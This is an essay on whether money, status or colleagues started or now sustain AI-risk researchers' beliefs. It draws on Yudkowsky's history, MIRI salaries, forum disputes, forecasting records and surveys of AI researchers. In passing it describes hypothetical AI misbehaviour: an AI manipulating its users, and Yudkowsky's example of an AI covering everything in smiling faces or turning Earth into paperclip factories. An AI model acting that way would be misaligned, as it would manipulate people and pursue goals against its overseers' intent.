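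But he was telling Atkins that the project had an additional, harder part, which the same institute would take on, not that Atkins should stop paying, and a donor who didn't want to die had a strong reason to fund that part. Until 2006, the institute's stated mission was still to create a self-improving AI, but a "Friendly" one. So telling Atkins this was less risky than telling him the whole plan was hopeless would have been.

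Most of this story also comes from Yudkowsky himself, looking back seven or eight years later, when his reputation already rested on having seen the danger. He may remember it perfectly, but the 2001 document shows only that he had taken up the subject by then, not why he had done so.

When the belief began depends on what counts as the belief. In 2001 Yudkowsky still regarded a safe design as a contingency plan in case his original theory was wrong. In *The Magnitude of His Own Folly*, he writes that in late 2002 he looked back at his 1997 plans and saw that they would have killed people. Until then he had accepted that he could fail but had not really felt that it might happen.

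His estimate of the danger then rose for twenty years. Garfinkel (2022), in *On Deference and Yudkowsky’s AI Risk Estimates*, reports that Yudkowsky remembers putting the chance of doom at around 50% in the early 2010s, and that by 2022 he was publicly treating it as virtually certain. Someone who says that Yudkowsky has believed in AI catastrophe since 2001 is therefore describing a contingency plan, an even chance and a near certainty as one belief. Even the 50% estimate dates from before the large grants, so the record is good evidence that they didn't start his belief. But it can't show that they had no part in the rise from 50%, because that came later. (AI also improved enormously over the same period.)

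### Bostrom's papers and Amodei's doubts

The philosopher Nick Bostrom was writing about the danger at about the same time, as an academic with no AI company or AI safety institute paying him. In a 2002 paper on existential risks, he listed a badly programmed superintelligence among the ways humanity might end. In his example, a superintelligence asked to solve a mathematical problem turns the solar system into a calculating device, killing the person who asked. Bostrom thought it would be misguided to put the chance of an existential disaster below 25%, but that figure also covered nuclear war, engineered diseases and much else, so it isn't an estimate of the risk from AI alone.

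In a 2003 paper on the ethics of advanced AI, Bostrom described a machine that is told to make paperclips and converts the Earth into paperclip factories. The example is now famous, but few people remember that the paper also favored building superintelligence as soon as possible, with great care. Bostrom thought this would minimize the overall risk because superintelligence could protect people from other dangers, such as nanotechnology. He had the fear that critics now attribute to funding, and he drew a conclusion from it that would suit any AI company.

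Dario Amodei's case matters most to the charge against companies because Alexander relies on it heavily. In October 2013 Amodei was a postdoctoral researcher in biophysics at Stanford. That month he joined Jacob Steinhardt, a computer science student, and Holden Karnofsky, who helped run the charity evaluator GiveWell, to discuss MIRI's strategy with Yudkowsky and the institute's director, Luke Muehlhauser. Karnofsky opened by saying that he, Amodei and Steinhardt often complained to each other about MIRI's strategy.

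Amodei clearly took the subject seriously in the 62-page transcript, Open Philanthropy's *A conversation about MIRI strategy* (2014). He talks about "potentially world-ending AIs" and suggests ways to stop an AI from manipulating the people who use it, such as limiting how many rounds of feedback it gets before they redesign it.

But Amodei spends much of the meeting arguing that Yudkowsky is too worried. Yudkowsky describes an AI that makes people smile by making them happy, until it becomes powerful enough to cover everything in smiling faces instead. Amodei replies that this would be a very strangely written AI. In its summary of the meeting, MIRI (2014) lists him and Steinhardt as finding this whole class of failures implausible. Amodei also suggests that many AIs capable of ending the world would first make some basic mistake about how the world works, and so would never get far enough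 to threaten anyone. He thinks it shouldn't be too hard to inspect the internal state of an AI that only answers questions. He never gives a probability of catastrophe.

Alexander writes that the heads of AI companies gave "the exact same warnings" before they had companies. That exaggerates what Amodei said in 2013, when he discussed the same danger but mostly to argue that one prominent account of it was wrong.

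A 2017 podcast interview, which Alexander also quotes, is a closer match. In it Amodei worries about an arms race in which organisations rush to develop AI and neglect safety, and he hopes they can learn to cooperate. He still had no company of his own, but OpenAI already employed him, mainly to work on safety. He sounds least alarmed in the early evidence that no AI salary could have influenced.

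### How much money there was before 2015

Defenders who say that the belief came before the money mean before large amounts of money. In February 2011, Karnofsky (2011) interviewed staff at Yudkowsky's institute and took notes on its finances. The institute was spending about $500,000 a year and had taken in between $500,000 and $700,000 over the previous year, including $250,000 from the investor Peter Thiel. Yudkowsky earned about $80,000, and the other full-time employees earned between $36,000 and $60,000. Visiting fellows got room and board, and a few also got $1,500 a month.

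These salaries were modest, but anyone who lived on one had something to lose by deciding that AI was harmless. So someone who joined in 2009 and formed her view there already had a financial incentive to hold it, though the generous incentives came later. Still, the organisation doesn't seem to have been motivated by money. When Karnofsky asked whether more funding would lead to more activity, the staff told him that they had no immediate plans to do more.

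Karnofsky is a better example than the staff of someone who believed in the danger but had nothing to gain from the belief. In the interview he agrees that unfriendly AI threatens humanity's existence, but says he is far from convinced that the institute has the right team or approach. In 2012 he published a long critique, *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*. He was deciding whether other people should give money to this cause, and he declined to recommend the institute even though he accepted the premise its funding depended on.

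People usually treat 2015 as the dividing line because funding grew sharply that year. In January, Elon Musk gave $10 million to the Future of Life Institute, a new nonprofit concerned with risks from technology. By the summer it had awarded about $7 million to 37 research projects, partly with money from Open Philanthropy. That was about 14 times what Yudkowsky's institute spent in 2011. In December, OpenAI's founders announced that its backers had pledged $1 billion.

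The line is not sharp. The *Timeline of AI safety* starts its period of growth in 2013, but it names Thiel and Jaan Tallinn as key funders before that. The institute's staff told Karnofsky that Tallinn had spent several days travelling around the Bay Area looking for someone with a good rebuttal to their ideas, failed to find one, and became a donor. Donors also have incentives, but they are not hoping to receive a grant.

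### Incentives that need no grant

The claim that no other incentive was at work is much harder to defend, because friendship, admiration and a sense of purpose leave fewer records than grants do.

Even a small group can provide a good deal of admiration. In February 2000, a year before Yudkowsky spoke to his backer, a mailing list called SL4 started for discussing superintelligent AI and threats to human existence. Such a list might have only a few hundred readers, but those are the people whose opinion its members care about, and someone who raises a deep new problem there will get noticed.

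Yudkowsky's own account suggests that status gave him a reason not to change course. People who wanted to build general AI respected those who had code, or who at least said they were ready to write some. Admitting that he wasn't ready meant losing much of their respect, and he thinks this was part of why he took so long to stop. The same admission may have raised his standing with other people. It is impossible to tell now which group's opinion mattered more to him in 2002, and he might not have known at the time.

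A sense of mission doesn't explain why Yudkowsky changed his mind either, because he had one before and after. In 2000 he thought he was helping to bring about the best thing that would ever happen, and by the end of 2002 he thought he had to help prevent the worst. A sense of mission might explain why he kept believing that the fate of the world depended on the problem he was working on. He noticed a temptation of this kind, and writes that when he finally saw his mistake, he refused to tell himself that he had almost destroyed the world, because that would have flattered his sense of his own importance.

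Another possible motive is the appeal of a worldview that explains everything. Garfinkel points out that Yudkowsky was predicting extinction before he feared AI. Until at least 1999, when he was about twenty, he expected powerful nanotechnology to arrive by 2010 and to wipe out humanity by default. He wanted superintelligence to arrive first because he thought nothing else could prevent this. A critic could conclude that Yudkowsky needs some approaching catastrophe to believe in, and that AI replaced nanotechnology in that role.

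Garfinkel draws a narrower conclusion, that Yudkowsky tends to express dramatic views with too much confidence. He also admits that he chose the examples because they were bad ones. Reflecting on the post later, he writes that he should have either dropped his overall claim about how much people should defer to Yudkowsky or defended it more explicitly. Even if Garfinkel is right, overconfidence isn't motivated reasoning, since some people are too sure even of things they gain nothing by believing. Overconfidence is a reason to discount Yudkowsky's estimate, but it isn't the reason critics usually give.

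Three co-founders of Mechanize, a start-up that works on making AI more capable, make a sharper attack. In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) say that the case Yudkowsky and his colleague Nate Soares make resembles theology. They argue that it concerns immensely powerful beings that don't exist yet and allows only two outcomes, solving the problem completely or dying. This criticizes the argument but doesn't explain why anyone accepts it. Such a belief does have attractions, though, because it makes one question more important than all the others, and makes the few people working on it more important too.

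The same belief implies that your children may not grow up. Most people would strongly prefer not to believe that, so wishful thinking should lead many of them to reject it. Nobody knows which of these motives was stronger in any of the early figures.

The evidence therefore supports a weaker conclusion than the argument needs. Money almost certainly didn't start the belief in Yudkowsky, Bostrom or Amodei. Admiration, purpose or the pleasure of a grand theory might have helped to start it, most plausibly in Yudkowsky, who had built his life around the subject, and least plausibly in Amodei, who had another career and turned up to disagree. No document rules these motives out, but none supports them either, and a critic who relies on them has to drop the complaint that people are "paid to be doomers".

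### The same reply from the other side

When *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* appeared on a discussion forum, a reader suggested that its authors' reasoning was motivated, since their company stands to profit if people stop worrying about AI. Matthew Barnett defended himself as Alexander defends Amodei, by saying that he had developed his core views before he was in a position to profit much from them. He pointed to hundreds of posts, comments and arguments since at least 2023 expressing his scepticism about AI risk. He added that, as far as he could remember, he had not intended to start an AI company until very shortly before he did.

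If Yudkowsky's writings from 2001 are good evidence that money didn't start his belief, then Barnett's from 2023 are good evidence that money didn't start his. It would be unreasonable to accept this reply only from the one you agree with. Barnett readily concedes that his stake is bigger, but even a large incentive can't cause a belief that came before it.

The two cases differ in whether people could foresee the money. People can respond to an incentive they expect, as students do when they become interested in whichever subject leads to the best jobs. In 2001 nobody could have expected that philanthropists would eventually spend a billion dollars a year on AI safety and security. By 2023 anyone who followed AI could see that building it could make people rich. This isn't evidence that Barnett was motivated by money, and he says he wasn't. But a short gap between the belief and the money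 is weaker evidence against motivated reasoning than a long one, especially when the money was already foreseeable.

Barnett also argued that he could have made more money by keeping quiet, or by starting a company that advertised its concern for safety while making AI more capable. Another reader answered that people will give up a lot to keep believing a flattering story about themselves. The same argument applies to researchers who gave up shares to warn about AI.

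Barnett thinks that money affects people's opinions less than most critics suppose, and that friends and colleagues affect them far more. If he is right, proving that a belief came before the money does little to support either side, because it doesn't account for social influence. Both Yudkowsky in 2001 and Barnett in 2023 had a circle of people who cared about these questions.

### How little early belief reveals about the present

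Even if all the historical claims were true, they wouldn't establish why someone holds the belief now, because a belief can start for one reason and last for another. Early belief might still be some evidence about why people hold it now, and an example with invented numbers shows how much.

Suppose that incentives now sustain the belief in 300 of 1,000 established researchers who believe in the danger, and that the other 700 would still believe without them. Suppose also that half of the 300 (150) and 60% of the 700 (420) held the belief before there was any money in it. Incentives then sustain the belief in 150 of the 570 early believers, so learning that someone believed early lowers the chance that incentives are sustaining her belief from 30% to about 26%.

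Knowing that a researcher believed early greatly weakens the claim that money started her belief. Suppose that money started the belief in 300 of the 1,000 researchers. Almost none of those 300 could have held it before the money arrived, but suppose that 6 appear to have done so because of errors in the recorded dates. Then only 6 of the 570 apparent early believers owe their belief to money, so learning that a researcher believed early lowers the chance that money started her belief from 30% to about 1%. It barely changes the chance that incentives keep the belief going.

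The result depends on how common early belief is among the people whose belief now rests on incentives. In the next table, that figure varies while early belief among everyone else stays at 60%.

| Early believers among those whom incentives now sustain | Chance that incentives sustain an early believer's belief |
|---|---|
| 20% | 13% |
| 50% | 26% |
| 60% | 30% |
| 75% | 35% |

A defender might argue for the top row. Someone who became convinced without any reward presumably found the arguments persuasive, and people who were once persuaded by arguments may be more likely to believe because of arguments today. On that assumption, early belief is quite strong evidence against the critic, although it still leaves about one chance in eight that the critic is right.

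A critic could argue that early belief makes it more likely that incentives sustain the belief. The people who believed early have had the longest time to build reputations, found organisations and make friends who agree with them. Someone who has warned the world for twenty years would have to admit in public that she had spent her career on a mistake, while a researcher who arrived in 2022 could change her mind and find another job with few people noticing. If this pressure is strong enough, defenders who cite early belief are supporting the critic's case.

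## Whether incentives now sustain or raise established researchers' estimates

Someone who became convinced of the danger in 2008 may have reasons unrelated to AI to keep that belief in 2026. She may also have reasons to worry less than she should. Finding out how much either kind of reason sways her requires evidence about her present situation.

### What a convinced researcher would lose by changing her mind

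Organisations, like individual researchers, can damage their reputations by changing their minds. In a strategy update, MIRI (2024) announced that persuading policymakers and the public would probably now come before its research on alignment, which means making AI systems pursue what people want. One reader worried that if MIRI based its message on alignment being hard, and alignment then seemed to go well for a few years, the institute might lose too much credibility to ever switch to another warning. A second reader thought MIRI should say what it believes, and that people should trust it less if it turns out to be wrong. That is a sensible rule for an audience, but it also means that an organisation loses trust by admitting a mistake.

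A job also affects what a researcher reads and writes about. Yarrow Bouchard, commenting on a forum copy of the essay by Barnett and colleagues, extends this to what organisations publish. Microsoft researchers reported "sparks" of general intelligence in the AI model GPT-4, and Bouchard doubts that the company would have published a report calling the same abilities mere tricks. Similarly, if a safety institute published its staff's alarming results but not the dull ones, the public record would become more alarming without anyone there changing their mind.

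Colleagues' approval may matter more than money. Barnett thinks so, and points out that many billionaires call for higher taxes. One billionaire's advocacy hardly ever changes her own tax bill, so it costs her little. Similarly, Nora's estimate has almost no effect on whether AI safety gets its next billion dollars from donors, so that money gives her little reason to keep her estimate high. She has more reason to care whether the institute will renew her contract and whether her friends will still want to have lunch with her.

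Some disagreement is clearly safe to voice. MIRI's announcement included an objection from a staff member, Lisa Thiergart, who thought research should keep a substantial share of MIRI's attention. But she was objecting to the plan, which is probably much easier to do among colleagues than disputing that AI is dangerous.

Grantmakers' expectations can push estimates down as well as up. In *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs*, Yudkowsky (2025) recalls staff at Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) telling him that MIRI's chances of a grant would depend on the outlook represented by two reports. In one, Ajeya Cotra expected transformative AI in about 30 years, and in the other, Joe Carlsmith put the risk of catastrophe at about 5%. Yudkowsky thought the danger was far greater, so if he remembers correctly, the field's largest donor was giving MIRI a reason to sound less worried.

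Yudkowsky asked readers to correct him if anyone with more alarming views had controlled substantial funding. The philosopher William MacAskill replied that Toby Ord, another Oxford philosopher, had expected such AI within about 15 years and put the risk at 10%. Ord added that in 2017 he had asked colleagues at an Oxford research institute for their dates, and the median answer was 2034. These replies show that people near the donor held a range of views, but they don't answer Yudkowsky's question about funding. Whoever is right, a donor who believes the risk is 5% gives applicants a reason to move their estimates toward 5%, whether they start at 1% or 90%.

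### Shares in AI companies

The strongest incentive to worry less is probably owning shares in an AI company. Thomas Kwa, a former intern at MIRI, says a researcher on OpenAI's Preparedness team starts at $310,000 to $460,000 a year, plus probably another $500,000 in equity. On those figures, more than half of her pay depends on the value of the company whose dangers she studies. Founders have much more at stake. Kwa thinks Barnett will probably be a billionaire if Mechanize succeeds.

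A shareholder in an AI company can be frightened of AI. Amodei puts the chance of things going very badly at 25%, so even a huge stake in Anthropic hasn't brought his estimate close to zero. A shareholder's stake may influence what she thinks should be done about the danger more than how likely she thinks it is. If she decided that her company ought to stop building AI, she would be arguing for losing most of her savings. She would be much more comfortable concluding that the danger is real and that the world is safer if careful people like her colleagues build advanced AI first. A survey that asked only for her probability of catastrophe would miss this bias.

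The same person can have incentives both to raise and to lower her estimate of the risk. A safety researcher at an AI company may own shares in it, which give her a financial reason to think the risk is low, and may also have colleagues who admire people for being alarmed. Nobody has measured which has more influence on her.

### The dispute over pay at MIRI

The best-documented argument about present incentives came in January and February 2026, in the forum discussion of Barnett and colleagues. A reader had suggested that the founders of Mechanize believed what would make them rich. Bouchard replied that the same suspicion could apply to MIRI, which paid Yudkowsky $600,000 a year and Nate Soares $235,000. If they announced that the risk of extinction was extremely low, Bouchard wrote, the money would very likely stop, and they would be out of a job with experience that didn't really transfer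 to other work. Bouchard added that MIRI's core views dated from about 2005 and hadn't changed despite the success of deep learning, the technique behind today's AI.

Bouchard's point was that accusations of bias are easy to make against anyone, and Bouchard later said that this wasn't a claim that either man was biased. But other readers took up the details, some of which can be checked against the tax filings collected in ProPublica's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute Inc*.

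| Year | MIRI's pay to Yudkowsky | MIRI's pay to Soares | Donations to MIRI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | $149,829 | $129,935 | $7.6 million |
| 2021 | $166,490 | $129,916 | $25.8 million |
| 2022 | $188,233 | $166,575 | $1.6 million |
| 2023 | $573,477 | $206,615 | $1.2 million |
| 2024 | $599,970 | $236,614 | $0.6 million |

Bouchard's salary figures are right, but Yudkowsky was already deeply pessimistic before his pay tripled in 2023. In late 2021 he wrote that the situation looked "incredibly grim", and by 2022 he was publicly treating catastrophe as virtually certain. So the raise didn't cause his pessimism, and it can't have increased his estimate much, because the estimate was already close to 100%. At most, the money could have kept him from lowering it.

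The donations don't fit Bouchard's story well, because they fell almost to nothing as MIRI grew more alarmed. At the end of 2024, MIRI (2024) was calling an extinction-level catastrophe "extremely likely" unless governments suspended the most advanced AI research, yet it had raised less that year than in any other since at least 2010. It may have asked for less because it still had $15.2 million, enough to cover its losses of about $5 million a year for three years. In the short run, Yudkowsky's salary therefore depended more on MIRI's board, which he chairs, than on keeping donors frightened.

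### Whether they could earn as much elsewhere

Kwa replied to Bouchard that these salaries aren't large for the AI industry. Another reader, RobertM, pointed out that Soares had been a software engineer at Microsoft and Google and could easily go back. Even Barnett, whose essay attacks Yudkowsky and Soares, called the charge that money influences Yudkowsky "very weak", and guessed that Yudkowsky could earn $600,000 a year in work unrelated to AI risk. But a reader called David T thought that only people with a good chance of a comparable job were giving anything up, and that MIRI's pay was very high compared with pay in nearly any other quasi-academic research.

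The gap between what someone earns by keeping her view and what she would earn after dropping it matters more here than the size of her salary. Suppose a director on $600,000 could get $550,000 elsewhere, and a junior researcher on $90,000 could get only $50,000. By changing her mind and leaving, the director would lose 8% of her income and the junior researcher 44%. The junior researcher therefore has more reason to fool herself, although critics cite salaries like the director's because they are striking.

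We don't know how big the gap is for Yudkowsky. RobertM thinks Yudkowsky's market value lies in writing and communication, and much of that value may come from his belief in AI catastrophe. Readers who bought *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* might not want a book that argues the opposite, but AI companies would presumably pay him a great deal to argue it.

Even a gap of zero would rule out only the financial incentive. If Yudkowsky changed his mind, he would still have to tell his friends and readers that he had been wrong for more than twenty years.

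### The gift and the changes of mission

Michael Dickens, another participant, believed that MIRI paid Yudkowsky so much because a donor had asked it to, so that Yudkowsky could afford to say AI wasn't a big risk after all and shut the institute down. Yudkowsky corrected him, explaining that the money was a one-time gift of cryptocurrency that had risen in value, and that it hadn't come through MIRI. Yudkowsky understood that the gift was partly meant to give him enough savings to feel freer to say what he thought or change his mind.

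The gift comes close to testing the maintenance claim, because someone tried to remove the financial incentive and the belief stayed. But Yudkowsky gives neither the amount nor the date, and a belief can outlast the incentive that shaped it, as Chen and Gesche found with the former advisers they studied. Savings also couldn't protect his reputation if he changed his mind. The gift is better evidence about the donor, who evidently worried that money might keep Yudkowsky from changing his mind and gave him some to prevent that.

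Yudkowsky's other defence was that he had changed MIRI's mission twice, in 2001 and in the early 2020s. If he had to change it a third time, he wrote, "history suggests that I would not be out of a job." The second change is well documented. In December 2020 Soares wrote that the research push MIRI had begun in 2017 had "largely failed", and in 2023 the institute turned to policy and public communication. A research institute has a reason not to announce that its research has failed, so this is good evidence that MIRI will give up a plan that donors have paid for.

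It is much weaker evidence that MIRI would give up the belief. In 2001 Yudkowsky decided that AI might be dangerous, and in the early 2020s he decided that nobody was going to make it safe in time. Both times he became more pessimistic. We don't know how donors would have reacted if he had become more optimistic.

Kwa thinks the donors might well have stayed. If Yudkowsky said that extinction was unlikely and turned to a finer question, such as whether AIs will respect human rights a million years from now, donors who shared his outlook would probably keep giving. They might even give more, because MIRI would be closer to mainstream opinion. The change would also fit MIRI's legal purpose, which its *Form 990* (2025), a tax filing, describes as ensuring that smarter-than-human intelligence has a positive impact. Someone who put the risk at 10% could happily work on that, though someone who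 put it at 0.1% would find it harder to explain why the work was urgent.

### Whether an unchanged view is a sign of bias

Bouchard's claim that MIRI's core views haven't changed since about 2005 is only partly right. MIRI says it has changed its main focus four times since then, and Yudkowsky has become far more pessimistic. But the central argument, that a superintelligent machine won't share human values unless someone solves a very hard problem first, has changed much less. Critics and admirers can interpret that stability differently, as bias or as conviction.

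An experiment by Kamijo and colleagues suggests that people are quick to see bias. It had 262 participants, who mostly played in pairs. In each round, an adviser drew balls from a hidden pot to work out whether the pot was red or blue, then recommended a colour to a guesser. Some advisers were biased because they earned money whenever the guesser picked a particular colour, even if it was wrong. When guessers knew that their adviser might be biased, they became less willing to follow advice the longer the adviser repeated it. When they knew that the adviser was unbiased, repetition didn't put them off, but they were still less willing to follow advisers who changed their recommendation.

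Yet repeating the same advice was a poor sign of bias. Over ten rounds, the unbiased human advisers reversed their advice 3.66 times on average and the biased ones 2.88 times, a difference that could be due to chance. An honest adviser also has good reason to stop changing her advice eventually, because once she has drawn thirty balls, three more will seldom change her mind.

If someone who has studied AI risk for twenty years is honest and well informed, new results should change her estimate less than they did at the start, so we can't infer much about incentives from its steadiness. We would learn more from what she did when a result went against her.

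### How researchers respond to unwelcome evidence

MIRI's strategy update describes two revisions to its outlook in 2023. Some staff became more pessimistic because GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 were more impressive than they had expected. The public and policymakers also took the warnings more seriously than MIRI had expected, and the situation now looked "a little less bleak" than it had a year earlier. These opposite revisions within a year count against the idea that MIRI only ever becomes more pessimistic. But the good news was partly that people had liked MIRI's own message, which is easy for MIRI to accept. It would be harder for MIRI to accept that somebody else had made real progress on alignment.

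Nora could check her revisions with arithmetic. Suppose her estimate is 20%, and a laboratory is about to publish a safety test of a new model. She would raise her estimate to 30% if the model failed and lower it to 15% if it passed. Those numbers are consistent only if she thinks the chance of failure is one in three, because a third of 30% plus two thirds of 15% is 20%. If she instead expects the model to fail four times out of five, her estimate after the test will be 27% on average. Either her estimate should already be 27%, or she is planning to raise it too much after a failure or lower it too little after a pass.

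This check catches a common mistake. Someone who correctly predicts a series of alarming results, but still raises her estimate sharply after each one, is counting evidence she had already taken into account. Outsiders could run the check too if researchers published these numbers before the results came in. It would reveal a bias but not its cause, since people with nothing to gain make the same mistake.

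### What people say after they leave

If a safety institute's pay and colleagues were sustaining its researchers' beliefs, some of those beliefs should fade after the researchers leave. ProPublica lists Evan Hubinger as a MIRI employee from 2020 to 2022, earning about $150,000 a year. He now works at Anthropic and still puts the chance of extinction within a decade above 10%.

His case is only weak evidence against the maintenance claim, because he leads a safety team, and his new colleagues probably respect worry about AI as much as his old ones did. He may also have given a higher number when he was at MIRI, in which case the inflation claim could be true of him even though the maintenance claim is false.

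Famous examples are a biased sample, because people who leave an organisation and go on warning about AI appear in the news, while people who leave because they have stopped worrying mostly get another job without publicity. A fair test would follow everyone who left a group of institutes in a given year, including those who went into unrelated work. The most informative cases would be people whose jobs ended because a grant ran out, since they lost the incentive for reasons unrelated to their opinions, whereas someone who resigns may have changed her mind first.

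### Whether forecasts err in the direction that incentives predict

If incentives lead people to exaggerate, the exaggeration should show up in forecasts that can be checked. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) scored 18 months of predictions about how fast AI would improve. His results concern progress, not catastrophe, but they test a popular version of the charge, that people with a stake in AI exaggerate what it can do.

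Leaders of AI companies exaggerated, but only slightly. Todd found that what they said would happen in six months usually took six to 18 months. Everyone else underestimated progress, and the general public and superforecasters (people with excellent records at predicting world events) did so more than AI experts. For example, superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to be earning a combined $90 billion a year by the end of 2026, but the companies reached $100 billion by July. In a survey from December 2024, over 1,000 AI researchers gave a median date of about 2054 for AI solving a famous open problem in mathematics. By October 2026, AI had solved hundreds of important open problems.

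The company leaders erred in the direction you would expect from their incentives. But the people with the least to gain made the largest errors, so having no stake doesn't guarantee accuracy. Someone who lowered AI experts' forecasts after hearing that the experts profit from hype would have ended up further from the truth.

Forecasters who warn of catastrophe also had an incentive to expect fast progress, since a danger fifty years away attracts few donors. *AI 2027*, a scenario from Kokotajlo's nonprofit, was among the most aggressive forecasts. Todd cites an estimate that real progress has been 70% to 90% as fast as it predicted, so the scenario was somewhat too fast overall. But it greatly underestimated revenue, predicting that the largest AI company would be earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning around $65 billion.

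Todd has a stake of his own, since he writes about advanced AI for a living, but he also scored his own forecasts and found that he had expected progress to be slower than it was. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reports less underestimation. The median forecasts in its survey were nearly exact on two tests of AI ability, fairly close on two more, and 20 percentage points too low on a fifth, a cybersecurity test. The degree of underestimation therefore varies with the forecasters and the question, but neither scoring suggests that forecasters as a group overestimated AI progress.

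Someone can be right about how fast AI will improve and wrong about whether it will kill anyone. We can't score catastrophe estimates the way we score forecasts of AI progress, because a catastrophe may leave nobody alive to check them, and a decade of survival can be only weak evidence for a lower estimate. Suppose one researcher puts the chance of extinction in each decade at 10% and another puts it at 1%. If everyone is still alive ten years later, the first gave that outcome 90% and the second gave it 99%, so the odds in favour of the second researcher increase by a factor of only 1.1. At that rate, it would take about 24 decades of survival to increase those odds tenfold.

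### Motive stories that fit either side

A commenter in *Mis-estimating one parameter can ruin the whole project*, a discussion on the blog Astral Codex Ten, used to think forecasters gave dates for advanced AI that were too early because they wanted to live to see it. He later came to think the dates were too late. He could explain either error by a motive, and concluded that adjusting forecasts by guessing at people's motives is easy to justify but "actively misleading".

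Reversals like this are common in the argument about AI risk. Critics say that safety researchers exaggerate the danger to attract grants or play it down to suit a cautious donor, and that company executives play it down to protect their shares or exaggerate it to advertise their product. Yudkowsky, the field's best-known pessimist, thinks something very like motivated reasoning kept Open Philanthropy, its largest donor, from being worried enough. In his view, its staff were earnest people who reached self-serving conclusions because they couldn't keep their beliefs free of "what plays well with our funders and friends".

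If one motive could explain a high estimate and an equally plausible one could explain a low estimate, the estimate is not evidence for either motive. A claim about motives can still be tested if it specifies a particular incentive, the direction in which it pushes estimates, and a time or group of people for which the incentive is different.

Yudkowsky became more pessimistic about AI before MIRI paid him, so the pay did not cause the change. It is harder to test whether his pay now keeps him pessimistic, because so far nothing has inclined him to become more optimistic.

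Dates also helped in *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs*, where one reply raised, in order to reject it, the cynical theory that Open Philanthropy had waited to release a report suggesting that advanced AI might arrive soon until ChatGPT's success made such views respectable. Someone who had worked on the report answered that its basic argument existed by December 2021 and that a nearly final version was ready well before ChatGPT came out. These dates refute the theory that the researchers reached their conclusion only once it was safe to do so, but not the theory that somebody held the report back, since that would also require the report to be ready early.

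Anthropic's stock market listing, if it goes ahead, could provide a better test than any of these. If owning shares makes people less worried, employees who sell most of theirs should become more worried than colleagues who keep them, even though both groups see the same news. Somebody would have to collect employees' estimates before the listing, because those already most worried may be the first to sell.

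## What the early figures' views tell us about people who joined after 2015

Leo joined a safety institute in 2022 for the pay, so he can't say he believed in the danger before anyone paid him. His defenders can only point to other people. They might argue that Yudkowsky and Bostrom were worried when there was hardly any money in AI safety, so the worry doesn't come from money and nobody should suspect that Leo's salary influenced his views.

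That argument generalizes from a few people in the early 2000s to someone who joined twenty years later, who had more to gain and had seen different evidence.

### Why Leo's case differs from Yudkowsky's

Before 2015, anyone who took up AI safety looked odd. In Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, David Krueger, an AI professor at the University of Montreal, recalls that until quite recently most academics dismissed the field as "very fringe". Naomi Saphra, who studies the inner workings of AI models, compares their attitude to people's suspicion of someone trying to recruit them to a religion. Those who joined anyway were probably unusually sure of the arguments or indifferent to their colleagues' opinions.

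Joining the field now requires neither. Saphra calls safety research a "super, super hot topic". Applications to MATS, which pairs newcomers with experienced researchers, rose about twentyfold in three years. MATS is now almost as hard to get into as Harvard, so a place there brings prestige as well as training. In 2011, a visiting fellow at Yudkowsky's institute got little more than room and board.

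Leo may have stronger incentives to hold his belief than Yudkowsky had, but he may also have better reasons for it, because the evidence has changed. In 2001 the case for catastrophe rested on thought experiments about machines that nobody knew how to build, whereas Leo could talk to GPT-4 a year after he started his job.

Suppose that before the funding arrived, 20 in every 1,000 people who read the arguments came to believe in the danger, and that 100 in every 1,000 do now. If today's readers are like the earlier ones, the old arguments account for 20 of those 100. Something else must account for the other 80, and we can't tell from the early figures' views whether it was better AI, a salary or a wish to fit in.

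Still, the arguments that convinced the early figures without a salary could have convinced Leo too. One of the more outlandish premises also had support beyond a single institute. In *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, Müller and Bostrom (2016) surveyed four groups of experts in 2012 and 2013, just before funding took off. The experts expected AI to become superintelligent less than 30 years after reaching a roughly human level.

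But almost anyone in the field could have been persuaded by the arguments alone. To judge whether Leo was, we need to compare him with people who have seen the same evidence and gain nothing from being worried. Academics who work on AI today are a much better comparison than Yudkowsky in 2001, who hadn't seen that evidence.

### What AI researchers outside the safety field think

The best-known surveys of AI researchers come from AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, reports the October 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers who had published in leading journals and conferences. Each answered one of three versions of a question about "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species".

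| What the researchers estimated | Median | Share who said at least 10% |
|---|---|---|
| The chance that AI causes this | 5% | 47% |
| The chance that human inability to control AI causes this | 10% | 51% |
| The chance that AI causes this within 100 years | 5% | 41% |

Losing control of AI is only one way it could cause extinction, so the median answer in the middle row should be no higher than the one above it, but it is twice as high. The team assigned the versions of the question at random, so the wording seems to have added five points to the median without anyone having a stake in the answer.

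Over half of the AI researchers in the 2024 survey that Alexander cites share Leo's belief that the chance is at least 10%, so his view is about average among them. He could have picked it up in many computer science departments. An estimate of 40% would be much further from the researchers' estimates, so a critic would have more to explain.

In the 2023 survey, some of the researchers also read a summary of a warning that the computer scientist Stuart Russell published in 2014, that with advanced AI "you get exactly what you ask for, not what you want". More than half called this a very important problem or one of the most important in the field. Russell published his warning before the large grants, and it evidently still persuades people who don't receive them. But the same researchers didn't generally think that working on this problem today was more valuable than working on other problems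 in AI.

Funding for AI safety grew enormously between 2016 and 2023, but the median probability that researchers gave to "extremely bad" outcomes from AI was 5% in 2016, 2022 and 2023. The median can stay the same while many answers change, because people tend to answer in round numbers, but the share who gave such outcomes at least a 10% chance fell from 48% in 2022 to 38% in 2023. These answers show no sign among AI researchers of the change in opinion that Sacks says donors bought among the public.

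### Whether the surveys exaggerate

Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* raises the possibility that the 2023 survey was biased towards alarm, which could happen if worried researchers were keener to answer. Katja Grace, who leads the surveys, responds in AI Impacts' *FAQ*. Her team wrote to about 20,000 researchers, and 15% of them took part. The invitation mentioned only "the future of AI progress", and about 95% of those who answered any question reached the end, so few people left when they saw questions about extinction.

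Her best evidence is that the researchers who had thought only "a little" or "very little" about the effects of smarter-than-human machines also had a median of 5%. People who have barely considered a subject are unlikely to fill in a long questionnaire to promote it.

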